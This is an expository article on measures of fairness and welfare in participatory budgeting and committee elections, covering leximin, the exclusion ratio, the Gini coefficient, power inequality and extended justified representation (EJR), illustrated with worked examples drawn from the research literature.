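Egalitarian welfare does not depend on how many people are affected. Sreedurga and colleagues prove that replacing a group of identical ballots with a single ballot does not change which results have the highest minimum welfare. They present this as a point in favour of diversity, which it is for small minorities. But suppose 9,999 residents want one project, one resident wants another, and the budget covers only one of them. Either choice has a minimum of 0, so the two are equally good by this measure.

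Egalitarian welfare, the welfare of the worst-off voter, tends to be 0 in a large electorate whichever projects the city funds, because one voter who approved only a losing project is enough. In Wrocław and Zabrze, where each resident can choose only one local project, it is 0 in a district under every rule unless the city funds every project that received a vote. Longer ballots make a score of 0 less certain, but among thousands of voters there is usually someone whose choices all lose. The greedy rule and equal shares then get the same score, even if one of them leaves far more voters with nothing they approved.

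The worst-off voter's welfare is more likely to be above 0 when people vote alike. In the 2018 vote in Powązki, a part of Warsaw, 3,482 voters cast only 16 different ballots, according to Sreedurga and colleagues.

### Leximin and the exclusion ratio

One way to break ties is leximin, which lists the voters' welfare from lowest to highest under each result. If the lowest values are equal, it compares the second-lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on, until one result has the higher value.

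Böhm, Bredereck and Fluschnik (2025), in *Properties of Egalitarian Sequences of Committees*, explain this with an example of four friends who must agree on breakfast, lunch and dinner. Each friend gives points to two options per meal. Choosing the options with the most points gives the friends 0, 3, 8 and 8 points, a total of 19. Fina, who has to leave before dinner, gets 0. The highest possible score for the worst-off friend is 3, and several plans reach it. One gives the friends 3, 3, 5 and 5 points, and another gives them 3, 4, 4 and 4. Leximin picks the second plan because its second-lowest score is 4 rather than 3, even though its total is 15 points and the first plan's is 16.

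Leximin is in effect a weighted total whose weights fall so steeply from the worst-off voter upwards that no gain to a better-off voter can make up for a loss to a worse-off one. (Gentler weights give measures between the minimum and the plain total.) Leximin's steep weights can lower total welfare considerably. For the three villages, Sreedurga and colleagues suggest two schools in X, one in Y and one in Z, which gives residents a cost satisfaction of $30 million, $14 million and $6 million respectively. Leximin would instead choose a single $20 million school in X, a $16 million school in Y and the same school in Z. It gives up $10 million of satisfaction for each of 10,000 people in X to add $2 million for each of 6,000 people in Y, and it leaves $8 million unspent because no remaining school is cheap enough.

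If the minimum is 0 either way, leximin has a simpler meaning. The result with fewer zeros wins, because its list reaches a positive number sooner. Leximin therefore begins by counting the voters who got nothing, and this count is useful on its own. Divided by the number of voters, it is the exclusion ratio:

$$\text{exclusion}(W) = \frac{|\{i : A_i \cap W = \varnothing\}|}{n}$$

In the ten-voter example, the Gini coefficient is 0.4 under the greedy rule and 0 under equal shares. For the three committees in the table, it is 0.34, 0.01 and 0, so unlike the minimum, it changes when 33 people gain from the election of d.

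Arithmetically, the exclusion ratio is a measure of total welfare, although it resembles the minimum. Rey and Maly describe a measure, named after the scholars Chamberlin and Courant, under which a voter's satisfaction is 1 if the city funds at least one project on their ballot and 0 otherwise. The average satisfaction is then 1 minus the exclusion ratio. Rey and Maly note that the researcher Annick Laruelle calls the corresponding total "Rawlsian" welfare. The label is a little misleading, because the total stays the same if one voter loses all their funded projects while another who had none gains one.

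The exclusion ratio also doesn't depend on how much a voter gets beyond the first project. In the 16th arrondissement of Paris, the €3,000 board game would have given 670 voters a funded project for about €4.50 each. The €560,000 sports refurbishment would have done the same for 775 voters at over €700 each. A city that wanted a low exclusion ratio would fund the board game first and then look for similar projects. The ratio also tends to fall when voters can approve more projects, so comparing two rules on the same ballots is safer than comparing two cities with different ballots.

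A rule designed to treat voters equally can still do badly on egalitarian welfare. Without a completion, equal shares would give village Z nothing, because its 2,000 residents hold a ninth of the budget, about $5.6 million, and their school costs $6 million.

### Rules that maximise the minimum

A city concerned with the worst-off voter could use maxmin participatory budgeting, the rule that Sreedurga and colleagues study. It selects the affordable sets of projects that give the worst-off voter the highest cost satisfaction. In the ten-voter example, it funds A, C and D, as equal shares does. In the village example, it selects every affordable set that includes the school in Z and at least one school in each of the other two villages. The cheapest such set costs $30 million, and the rule treats it as equal to one that also spends the remaining $20 million.

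Sreedurga and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. An outlier with unusual wishes can spoil the result for everyone, and a voter who approves only cheap projects has low welfare by definition. The school in Z costs $6 million, so the minimum welfare can never exceed $6 million, and the rule can't distinguish between outcomes in which every resident has reached that level. They reply that real voters often fall into 10 to 20 groups with similar wishes, and that voters who approve only cheap projects often aren't excited by the proposals. The first reply is plausible for places like Powązki, but the second is weak because a resident who wants only a pedestrian crossing may want it very much.

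Under cost satisfaction, lowering a project's price can also, oddly, ruin its chance of being funded. For example, suppose there are three voters, a budget of 12 and four projects that cost 4 each. Voter 1 approves two projects, and the others approve one each. The rule funds the projects of voters 2 and 3 and either one of voter 1's, giving each voter a welfare of 4. If the proposers of one of voter 1's projects cut its price to 3, it is certain to lose, because funding it would leave voter 1 with only 3. Count satisfaction would avoid this, since a lower price would leave every voter's welfare unchanged and only make the project easier to fit within the budget.

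A project that every voter approves can also go unfunded. Suppose the budget is 6 and there are two voters. Both approve a project that costs 1, and each also approves a different project that costs 3. The rule funds the two expensive projects, which gives each voter a welfare of 3 but leaves no money for the project they both approve.

In the rule's favour, Sreedurga and colleagues prove that it has a property they call maximal coverage. Roughly, the rule should not fund a project whose supporters all have another funded project if the money could go to someone who has nothing. But their proof shows that this property guarantees little in a large election. If no affordable set of projects gives every voter something, every affordable set has a minimum of 0, so they all tie, including the set that funds nothing. Each excluded voter's project then appears in some winning set, which is enough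 to satisfy the definition. A city would still need another way to choose between the tied sets, such as leximin or the exclusion ratio.

The same problem affects their tests on real ballots. Finding the projects that give the worst-off voter the highest possible welfare is computationally hard in general, so they designed a shortcut. It first solves an easier version of the problem, in which the city can fund fractions of projects. It then funds whole projects in order of how much money they received in that solution, until the next one doesn't fit the budget. The shortcut achieved the highest possible minimum welfare in every real election they tested, but this is only an achievement in elections where that minimum is above 0, since any set of projects achieves a minimum of 0.

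Böhm and colleagues tested how much such rules reduce total welfare. Their elections choose several committees from separate lists of candidates, and a voter's welfare is their satisfaction with all the committees together. They found no real elections of this type, so they built 7,888 from existing rankings. In one dataset, they sorted the songs in Spotify's daily charts by genre. Each voter approved their two favourite candidates on each list, and in the main experiment two candidates per list generally won.

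The rule that maximises the total reached the best possible minimum in only 20% of these elections, although its minimum was within 12% of the best on average. Leximin, which protects the worst-off voters, reached the best total in 11% of the elections and was 3% below it on average. A faster rule, which repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves the leximin comparison, reached the best minimum in 89% of them.

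The researchers also tried maximising the minimum and then using the total to break ties, but this raised the average total only to 98% of the best possible. The rule also had a weakness when separate groups of voters cared about separate lists. If one group could never do well, the best it could do set the minimum for everyone, as the cheap school in Z does for the villages, and the rule stopped protecting the worst-off in the other groups. In about 90% of the elections with such groups, its results differed from what the groups would have chosen in separate votes. Leximin always gives the same results as separate votes, which is one reason Böhm and colleagues recommend it.

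The 3% figure probably understates the loss of total welfare in participatory budgeting. All candidates in the elections behind that figure cost the same, and voters had several lists on which they could get something they liked. The villages have only one budget, and their schools have very different prices. The set that Sreedurga and colleagues suggest for them has a total welfare of $396 billion, 21% below the maximum, and leximin's choice has $308 billion, 38% below the maximum.

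## The Gini coefficient of voter welfare

The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use to measure income inequality, takes account of the welfare gap between every pair of voters. Total welfare and minimum welfare leave out most of these differences, because the total doesn't change if one voter loses exactly what another gains, and the minimum depends only on the worst-off voter.

To calculate it, sort the n voters from the highest welfare to the lowest, and write v₁ for the highest number and vₙ for the lowest. Then

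$$G = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i-1)\,v_i}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i}$$

The multipliers 2i − 1 are the odd numbers, so with ten voters the best-off voter's welfare counts once and the worst-off voter's counts 19 times. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so if all voters have equal welfare, the fraction is 1 and G is 0.

In the ten-voter example, the greedy rule gives five voters a cost satisfaction of 100, one voter 60 and four voters nothing. The first five multipliers add up to 25 and the sixth is 11, so the numerator is 25 × 100 + 11 × 60 = 3,160. The denominator is the number of voters times their total satisfaction, or 10 × 560 = 5,600, so G is 1 − 3,160/5,600, or about 0.44.

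Equal shares gives six voters 60, three voters 30 and one voter 10. The first six multipliers add up to 36, the next three to 45, and the last is 19. The numerator is 36 × 60 + 45 × 30 + 19 × 10 = 3,700 and the denominator is 4,600, so G is 1 − 3,700/4,600, or about 0.20. The same calculation works for the other measures of welfare.

| Measure of welfare | Gini, greedy | Gini, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
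| Cost satisfaction | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Count satisfaction | 0.45 | 0 |
| Relative satisfaction | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Share | 0.44 | 0 |

The exclusion ratio is separate from these figures. It is 0.4 for the greedy result and 0 for equal shares, whichever measure of welfare one uses.

### Gaps between voters and the Lorenz curve

A second formula gives the same number and shows better what it means. Writing v̄ for the average welfare,

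$$G = \frac{1}{2\bar{v}} \cdot \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |v_i - v_j|$$

The double sum divided by n² is the average gap between two voters drawn at random, where the same voter can be drawn twice. Under the greedy rule, the average gap in cost satisfaction is 48.8 and mean satisfaction is 56, so G is 48.8/112. Under equal shares, the average gap is 18 and mean satisfaction is 46, so G is 18/92.

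G can also be defined graphically, using the Lorenz curve. This curve plots the share of total welfare held by each fraction of the electorate, counting from the worst-off voter up. If everyone fares equally, the curve is a straight diagonal, because the bottom 40% of voters have 40% of the welfare. Otherwise it sags below the diagonal, and G is the area between the two lines divided by the total area under the diagonal. The bottom 40% have none of the cost satisfaction in the greedy result and 22% under equal shares.

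With n voters, the highest possible value of G is (n − 1)/n rather than 1. If the city funded only project D, voter 10 would have all the welfare and G would be 0.9. In a real city, n is so large that the difference from 1 is negligible.

### From incomes to votes

The statistician Corrado Gini published a book on measures of variability, *Variabilità e Mutabilità*, in 1912. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, count 13 formulations of the index in it. Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, describes a more gradual development, in which the 1912 book introduced the average gap, a 1914 paper turned it into a ratio, and in 1915 Gaetano Pietra worked out the exact link with the curve Max Lorenz had published in 1905. The formula used today is Pietra's version.

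English-speaking economists learned of this work from Dalton's *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920). Dalton thought that unequal incomes mattered because they waste economic welfare. Gini replied in 1921 that his methods measured the inequality of incomes and wealth, not of welfare. Applying the coefficient to voters' satisfaction ignores this distinction, because satisfaction is a number the researcher assumes. The share is closer to what Gini meant to measure, because it is an amount of money.

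For half a century, the coefficient was mainly a statistical tool. Then Atkinson (1970) argued in *On the measurement of inequality* that it and similar measures rest on unstated assumptions about social welfare. In *How Has the Literature on Gini's Index Evolved*, Xu (2004) credits Blackorby and Donaldson (1978) with systematically studying which view of social welfare lies behind each measure, in *Measures of relative equality and their meaning in terms of social welfare*.

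*Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting* took its formula from Blackorby and Donaldson and applied it to votes on projects. It compares groups of voters, such as districts, by their average welfare. In its main example, one district has three residents and another has two. After two years of votes, average cost satisfaction is 17⅔ in the first and 8 in the second. In the third year, the city can bring both averages to 17⅔, and the Gini coefficient between the districts to 0, by funding a single project that costs 9⅔ and has supporters only in the second district. If the city measured welfare by share instead, the averages would start at 5⅓ and 2, and it would have to fund two other projects to bring both to 5⅔. A city that uses the Gini coefficient as its goal therefore has to choose a measure of welfare first.

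Comparing groups by their averages can also hide large differences within a district, even when the averages are equal. Van Puyenbroeck (2008), in *Proportional Representation, Gini Coefficients, and the Principle of Transfers*, found a related problem in parliamentary elections, where researchers use the coefficient to compare parties' seats with their votes. Inconsistencies arise when the unit of comparison is the party, but not when it is the individual voter.

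Later studies of participatory budgeting mostly compare individual voters. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) reports separate Gini coefficients for cost satisfaction and the share. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses the coefficient alongside utilitarian and egalitarian welfare.

### Transfers from better-off to worse-off voters

The main argument for the coefficient is that it satisfies what Dalton called the principle of transfers. If a richer person gives money to a poorer one, inequality should fall, as long as the transfer is smaller than the difference between what they have. If one person has 60 and another has 10, a transfer of 25 makes them equal and a transfer of 50 makes them swap places. Any transfer below 50 narrows the gap, and a larger one widens it.

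The first formula shows why the Gini coefficient behaves this way. A transfer leaves the total unchanged but moves welfare from a place with a small multiplier to a place with a larger one. If an amount ε moves down from place i to place k without changing the order, G falls by

$$\frac{2(k-i)\,\varepsilon}{n\sum_j v_j}$$

Gastwirth points out in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes* that the effect of a transfer on G depends on how many places it spans in the ranking, not on how far apart the two people are in money. Suppose that under equal shares, 5 units of cost satisfaction moved from voter 1, who has 60, to voter 10, who has 10. Voter 1 would drop to sixth place, so the transfer would span four places and lower G by about 0.009. A transfer of 5 units to voter 10 from voter 7, who has 30, would span only one place and lower G by a quarter as much.

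Atkinson concluded that the coefficient gives the most weight to transfers in the middle of the distribution, and many authors have repeated this as a criticism. Gastwirth replied that a transfer from the top to the bottom has the largest effect because it spans the most places in the ranking. Both points seem right. For a given gap in welfare, a transfer spans more places where people are crowded together, which for incomes is usually the middle.

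A city can redistribute satisfaction only by funding different projects, and whether this amounts to a transfer between voters depends on the measure of welfare. Replacing B with C and D lowers the shares of voters 1 to 5 by 8 each and raises those of voters 7 to 10 by 10 each. The better-off voters lose a total of 40 and the worse-off gain the same amount, so by share the change is a series of transfers and counts as an improvement under Dalton's principle. By cost satisfaction, voters 1 to 5 lose a total of 200 and voters 7 to 10 gain a total of 100. Dalton specified that his principle applies only when the total and the number of people stay the same, so it can't be used to judge this change, even though G falls from 0.44 to 0.20.

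### How much of the coefficient is exclusion

Suppose a fraction q of the voters get nothing and the rest all get the same amount. Then m = (1 − q)n voters get something. The first m odd numbers add up to m², so the fraction in the first formula is m²/(nm), or 1 − q. The Gini coefficient is therefore q, which is also the exclusion ratio.

If the voters who got something fare unequally, let G₊ be the Gini coefficient among them alone. The same steps give

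$$G = q + (1-q)\,G_{+}$$

In a given outcome, the coefficient is therefore never lower than the exclusion ratio. For cost satisfaction under the greedy rule, q is 0.4 and G₊ is only about 0.06, because five of the six voters with a funded project have 100 and the other has 60. Nearly all of the coefficient of 0.44 comes from the four voters who got nothing.

When many voters lose completely, a chart of Gini coefficients may therefore show little that a chart of exclusion ratios would not. The two measures differ more when few voters lose completely. In the election with a hundred voters and three seats, the committee a, b, c has an exclusion ratio of 0.34 and a Gini coefficient for count satisfaction of 0.34. The committee a, b, d has 0.01 and 0.14, and the committee a, d, e has 0 for both. The committee a, b, d leaves out only one voter, but 66 voters have two approved members and 33 have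 one, and this difference accounts for almost all of its Gini coefficient.

So the same coefficient can also describe results that most people would probably want to tell apart. A coefficient of 0.4 can mean that 40% of voters got nothing and the others fared equally, or that everyone got something but half the voters fared nine times as well as the other half.

### The level of welfare and levelling down

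Halving every voter's welfare leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, because it halves both the average and the gaps between voters. The Amsterdam study divides each voter's cost satisfaction by the budget, and *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* divides it by the cost of the funded projects. The two methods can produce different averages from the same outcome, but always the same Gini coefficient. Economists usually list this insensitivity to scale among the properties a good measure of inequality should have, according to Pellegrino, although Dalton rejected it. By his definition, raising all incomes in proportion reduces inequality, since money makes less difference to people who have more of it.

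For judging an election, however, the level matters. A city that funds half as much for everyone has done worse, and the coefficient gives no sign of it. If the city funds nothing, everyone has 0. The formula then divides 0 by 0, but the result is perfectly equal by any ordinary standard. *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting* notes that an empty outcome is the only way to guarantee equal welfare in every election, and it leaves empty outcomes out when it defines the least unequal one. (Checking whether an outcome is the least unequal is also computationally hard.)

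Leaving out the empty outcome doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the city in the ten-voter example funds only A, which costs 60. Six voters have a cost satisfaction of 60 and four have nothing, so G is 0.40. Funding B with the remaining 40 units of money would raise five voters from 60 to 100 and leave nobody worse off, but G would rise to 0.44. Someone who judged outcomes only by G would therefore tell the city not to fund B. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means increasing equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

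Conversely, a gain for someone who is already doing well may lower the coefficient. For example, five voters might have welfare of 0, 0, 5, 6 and 10. Suppose the welfare of the fourth voter, who is above both the average and the median, rises from 6 to 9. The average gap between voters grows, but average welfare grows proportionally more, so G falls from 0.50 to 0.48. Cowell and Flachaire (2018) call this behaviour anomalous and trace it to the division by the average, which many other inequality measures also use. By Gastwirth's rule of thumb for large populations, if G is 0.30, a small gain for anyone in the bottom 65% lowers it, and a gain for anyone in the top 35% raises it.

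The coefficient also doesn't depend on who is at the bottom. If voters 1 to 4 got nothing and voters 7 to 10 got their welfare instead, every figure would stay the same. This is right for a single vote, where voters' identities shouldn't matter. But if a city votes every year, the yearly coefficients are the same whether one neighbourhood always loses or the neighbourhoods take turns. Calculating G from each voter's total welfare over the years would reveal the difference.

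### One family of weights

The obvious remedy for levelling down is to combine the coefficient with the average. Multiplying the average by 1 − G gives

$$\bar{v}\,(1-G) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-1)\,v_i$$

The Gini coefficient here is a weighted average of the voters' welfare in which the weights rise steadily from the best-off voter to the worst-off. With ten voters, the best-off has a weight of 1/100 and the worst-off 19/100. Xu interprets the result as the level of welfare that, if every voter had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution.

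For cost satisfaction, the inequality-adjusted average is 56 × (1 − 0.436) = 31.6 under the greedy rule and 46 × (1 − 0.196) = 37.0 under equal shares. The greedy rule has the higher unadjusted average, but equal shares has the higher adjusted one. Adding project B to project A also raises the adjusted average, as it should, from 21.6 for A alone.

Utilitarian welfare, egalitarian welfare and the Gini coefficient each correspond to a way of weighting voters by their rank from best-off to worst-off. Utilitarian welfare weights all voters equally, which gives the average, and egalitarian welfare puts all the weight on the worst-off voter, which gives the minimum. The Gini weights are in between, but in a large electorate they are much closer to equal weights. Among 18,000 voters, the worst-off voter has only about twice the weight of the voter in the middle, so one unlucky voter can't decide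 the comparison, as can happen with egalitarian welfare.

The next table shows the effect of this compromise for the three villages with a school budget of $50 million. It compares spending everything in village X, the set of schools that Sreedurga and colleagues suggest, and the leximin outcome. Amounts are in millions of dollars per resident.

| Outcome | Residents of X, Y and Z | Average | Gini | Average × (1 − Gini) |
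|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 50, 0, 0 | 27.8 | 0.44 | 15.4 |
| Suggested set | 30, 14, 6 | 22.0 | 0.22 | 17.3 |
| Leximin | 20, 16, 6 | 17.1 | 0.12 | 15.1 |

Leximin has the lowest Gini coefficient of the three but also the lowest adjusted welfare. The suggested set has the highest adjusted welfare, although it has neither the highest average welfare nor the least inequality.

However, these weights are only one choice among many. Bossert and Dutta (2018), in *The Measurement of Welfare Change*, discuss the family of "generalized Gini" measures, which give every voter a positive weight and worse-off voters larger ones. All of these measures satisfy the principle of transfers, and Bossert and Dutta see no firm ethical reason to prefer one over another. The choice can change which rule wins. If someone cares half as much about inequality and multiplies the average by 1 − G/2, the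 greedy rule beats equal shares by 43.8 to 41.5. The two results tie when G is multiplied by about 0.65.

There is a way to tell when the choice of weights matters. Start with the worst-off voter and add up welfare one voter at a time. If one outcome is never behind at any step, and is ahead at some step, it is better under every set of weights in the family. If the lead changes hands, some weights favour one outcome and some favour the other. For the two results in the example, the running totals of cost satisfaction are:

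| Voters counted, from the worst-off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 160 | 260 | 360 | 460 | 560 |
| Equal shares | 10 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 160 | 220 | 280 | 340 | 400 | 460 |

Equal shares leads for the first seven voters, and the greedy rule leads from the eighth onwards. Which rule does better on cost satisfaction therefore depends on how strongly one favours the worse-off.

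Dividing each row by its final total gives the Lorenz curves. They don't cross, and equal shares is more equal at every point. Atkinson proved that if two distributions have the same average and their Lorenz curves don't cross, the more equal one is better. That result doesn't apply here because the greater equality of equal shares comes with a lower average, 46 instead of 56.

Both outcomes have an average share of 10. The running totals under equal shares are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, while those under the greedy rule are lower until the tenth voter, where they also reach 100. Every set of weights in the family therefore ranks equal shares higher. More generally, outcomes that spend the same amount on projects with supporters have the same average share, so the Gini coefficient of the share can't hide a difference in level between them.

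### Voters who approve only cheap projects

Faliszewski and colleagues considered the Gini coefficient for comparing voting rules and called it problematic for cost satisfaction. Some residents vote only for cheap local projects, while others mainly support large ones. Their cost satisfaction will differ a lot even if the rule treats them all well, so the coefficient partly reflects differences in what people voted for.

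In the ten-voter example, for instance, the city spends exactly 10 on every voter under equal shares, so the Gini coefficient of the share is 0, but the coefficient of cost satisfaction is 0.20. Voter 10 has a cost satisfaction of only 10 because the one project this voter approved costs 10, and voters 7 to 9 have 30 for the same reason, although all four got everything they asked for. No other affordable set of projects gives a lower coefficient, so no voting rule could get below 0.20 on these ballots.

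The objection is strongest when someone reads a coefficient on its own or compares two cities. If two rules are run on the same ballots, differences in what people approved affect both coefficients, so a drop from 0.44 to 0.20 can't come from the ballots alone. But the rule with the lower coefficient isn't necessarily fairer. Suppose half the voters approve two projects, which cost 50 and 10, and the other half approve only a third project, which costs 10. A city with a budget of 100 can afford all three. The coefficient is 0 if the city leaves out the large project and 0.36 if it funds all three. Leaving out the large project would deny the first group something it could pay for from its own half of the budget, only because the second group wanted something cheap.

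It is also not entirely clear that voters whose approved projects cost little chose their low satisfaction, since people can only approve what is on the list. Faliszewski and colleagues note that in some Warsaw districts nobody submits popular projects, and that residents there would rather fund citywide ones. For these voters, low satisfaction as measured by cost may reflect a real disadvantage. That disadvantage arises before the vote, so no counting rule can fully repair it.

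Relative satisfaction would remove the effect of ballots that approve only cheap projects, but its Gini coefficient under equal shares is still 0.13, because voters 1 to 5 score lower for having approved B as well as A. Count satisfaction doesn't depend on the price of projects but does depend on how many a voter approved.

Researchers haven't settled whether to keep using the coefficient. Faliszewski and colleagues still chart it for each rule in their appendix. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026), which compares rules on more than 1,300 elections, omits it and instead measures fairness by the exclusion ratio and the number of times an outcome violates a proportionality requirement.

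### Power inequality and head-to-head margins

Faliszewski and colleagues use three other measures in their main comparison, along with the average and the exclusion ratio. The first is power inequality, which measures how far voters' shares are from an equal part of the budget:

$$\text{power inequality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|\text{share}_i - B/n\right|}{B/n}$$

In the example, an equal part is 10. Under the greedy rule, five voters get 8 more than this, voter 6 gets 10, and four voters get 10 less. The average distance from an equal part is 8, so power inequality is 0.8. Under equal shares it is 0. The highest possible value is close to 2, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Gini coefficients. If the city spends the whole budget on projects with supporters, half of the power inequality is the fraction of the money that would have to move between voters to make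 all shares equal. For the greedy result this is 40%, or 40 units, which is the cost of B.

Power inequality compares shares with a fixed target, so it counts unspent money against a rule. Funding nothing gives 1 instead of a perfect 0. But the measure can still favour levelling down. Funding A alone gives 0.4, because six voters have exactly the target of 10 and four have nothing. Adding B doubles the figure to 0.8, so by this measure, too, the city should keep the money rather than fund B.

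Power inequality also fails the principle of transfers. Dalton called the same type of measure, the average distance from the mean, "a bad measure" because it ignores transfers between two people on the same side of the mean. His example was a tax on people just above the mean that pays for extra comforts for millionaires. In a vote, suppose two residents each have a share of 5 where an equal part would be 10. If one had 10 and the other had nothing instead, their distances from the equal part would still add up to 10. Power inequality would stay the same, although one resident would now have no funded project. The Gini coefficient of the share would rise.

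The problem of cheap ballots also partly remains. If five of ten voters approve only the same single project, and it costs 10, no rule can give any of them a share above 2. With a budget of 100, an equal part is 10, so each of the five falls at least 8 short, which adds at least 0.4 to the power inequality of every possible outcome. The definition of fair share lowers the target for such voters, but power inequality is measured against B/n for everyone.

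The other two measures compare rules directly. The dominance margin of one rule over another is the fraction of voters who are strictly better off under the first. The improvement margin is that fraction minus the fraction who are strictly better off under the second. In the example, voters 1 to 5 are better off under the greedy rule, so its dominance margin over equal shares is 0.5. Voters 7 to 10 are better off under equal shares, so its dominance margin over the greedy rule is 0.4 and its improvement margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

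These margins handle cheap ballots better than the other measures do. They compare each voter only with the same voter under the other rule, so it doesn't matter that voter 10 could never have reached a cost satisfaction of 60. They also don't depend on whether one person's satisfaction is worth as much as another's. In this example, all four measures of welfare give the same margins.

But the margins don't account for the size of each gain or loss. One voter's second project counts as much as another voter's first, so the larger group wins. An improvement margin is in effect a majority vote between two outcomes, and one of the main reasons for looking beyond the greedy rule was the worry that a majority could take the whole budget. A positive margin would mean that equal shares wins even a majority vote, but the negative margin here isn't much evidence that equal shares is less fair.

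Majority votes can also form a cycle. Suppose the budget pays for two projects of equal cost, and three rules choose three different pairs. Voter 1 approves both projects in the first pair and one in the second. Voter 2 approves both in the second pair and one in the third, and voter 3 approves both in the third pair and one in the first. Two of the three voters are better off with the first pair than the second, two with the second than the third, and two with the third than the first. Each rule has an improvement margin of a third over the next, so no rule beats both of the others.

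## What theory proves about trading one measure against another

None of the measures so far directly tests proportionality, the requirement that a group with common wishes control a part of the outcome that matches its size. The usual formal test is extended justified representation (EJR). In a committee election with n voters and k seats, each seat corresponds to n/k voters. Whenever a group of at least ℓ · n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, EJR requires at least one member of the group to have ℓ or more approved candidates on the committee. Peters and Skowron (2019) proved in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* that equal shares always satisfies EJR.

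A guarantee that covers one member of a group can be impossible to extend to every member. Suppose nine voters fill three seats, so three voters are enough to claim one seat. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve candidate a, voters 3, 4 and 5 approve b, voters 5, 6 and 7 approve c, and voters 7, 8 and 9 approve d. Each candidate has enough supporters for a seat. But voters 2, 4, 6 and 8 each approve only one candidate, all different, so filling three seats leaves at least one of these voters without a candidate they approve.

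EJR also protects more people than its wording suggests, because it applies to smaller groups within a large one. Suppose there are as many seats as voters, and ten voters approve the same ten candidates. At least one of them must approve ten committee members, at least one of the other nine must approve nine, and so on down to one. The ten voters therefore approve at least 5.5 committee members on average.

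The size threshold is strict, though. In the three-seat election with a hundred voters, one seat's worth is 33⅓ voters. The 33 supporters of d fall just short of that, and the 66 supporters of a, b and c fall just short of two seats' worth. The committee a, b, c therefore satisfies EJR even though 34 voters support none of its members. If the one supporter of e had not voted, one seat's worth would be 33 voters, and the committee would have to include d and two of a, b and c.

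When projects have different costs, a group can claim any set of projects that all its members approve and that costs no more than the group's proportional share of the budget. The usual version of the test is EJR up to one project. It requires that, if the city doesn't fund the whole set, funding one more project would make at least one member better off than the set would have. Equal shares always passes this test, but the greedy result in the ten-voter example fails it. Voters 7 to 9 are 30% of the electorate and can claim project C, which costs 30% of the budget. Adding C to the greedy result would make them only as well off as their claim would, not better off.

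### The highest price in total welfare

Proportionality can greatly reduce total welfare. Lackner and Skowron (2018), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules*, construct elections that show how large the loss can be. In one with 100 seats and 100 voters, ten voters approve the same 100 candidates. The other 90 voters approve one candidate each, all different.

The committee with the highest total consists of the bloc's 100 candidates. But each voter makes up one seat's worth of the electorate, so under EJR each of the 90 is entitled to their candidate, which leaves ten seats for the bloc.

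| | Highest total | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Approved members, each of the 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Approved members, each of the 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Total count satisfaction | 1,000 | 190 |
| Lowest count satisfaction | 0 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient of count satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Gini coefficient of the share | 0.90 | 0 |

The proportional committee here gives 81% less total count satisfaction than the committee with the highest total, although 90 of the 100 voters are better off with it. Measured by share, there is no loss. If each seat costs 1, the proportional committee gives every voter the average share of 1. The proportional committee also does slightly better under the Gini weights. Its average count satisfaction multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient is 1.09, compared with 1.00 for the committee with the highest total.

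Ten is the worst possible size for the bloc. With k seats, k voters and a bloc of s, the highest total is sk. The proportional committee gives s seats to the bloc, which adds s² to the total, and one seat to each of the other k − s voters. The ratio of the two totals is

$$\frac{s^2 + (k - s)}{sk} = \frac{1}{s} + \frac{s}{k} - \frac{1}{k}$$

This share is smallest when s is the square root of k, where it equals 2/√k − 1/k. For 100 seats, that is 0.2 − 0.01, or 19%. With a bloc of either 50 or two, the proportional committee would keep 51% of the highest total, because a large bloc can claim much of the committee anyway and a small one adds little to the total.

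No proportional rule can guarantee more than this ratio when k is a square number. Brill and Peters (2023), in *Completing Priceable Committees*, found a rule that reaches it. Their Greedy Justified Candidate Rule repeatedly elects the candidate with the largest group of supporters who can still claim another seat, and then fills any empty seats in order of votes. They also proved that equal shares, completed with the greedy rule, guarantees 2/√k − 2/k, or 0.18 for 100 seats. (Baychkov, Brill and Peters later corrected a minor error in that proof.)

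The two rules do this well because they start out like the greedy rule, electing the candidates with the most votes. They pass over a popular candidate only when one of that candidate's supporters already approves of several elected members who are at least as popular. They elect candidates with less than one seat's worth of supporters only to fill leftover seats. If the first candidate passed over has α seats' worth of supporters, the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule keeps at least 1/α + α/k − 1/k of the highest total, the same expression as for a bloc of s voters.

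EJR alone isn't enough for this guarantee. Brill and Peters construct committees that satisfy EJR but have a total not far above 1/k of the highest. This is possible because EJR applies only to groups that agree on many candidates. A stricter version, EJR+, removes that limitation. If a candidate with ℓ seats' worth of supporters loses, EJR+ requires that at least one of those supporters approve ℓ members of the committee. Both equal shares and the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule satisfy EJR+.

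### What each committee rule guarantees

Lackner and Skowron calculate two guarantees for each of the main committee rules. One is the fraction of the highest possible total that the rule always reaches. The other is the same fraction for the number of represented voters, their term for voters who approve at least one committee member. The more voters a committee represents, the lower its exclusion ratio.

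When costs are equal, the greedy rule maximises total welfare. The Chamberlin–Courant rule maximises the number of represented voters, and its sequential version repeatedly adds the candidate who represents the most voters not yet represented. Monroe's rule is similar but assigns each committee member about the same number of voters.

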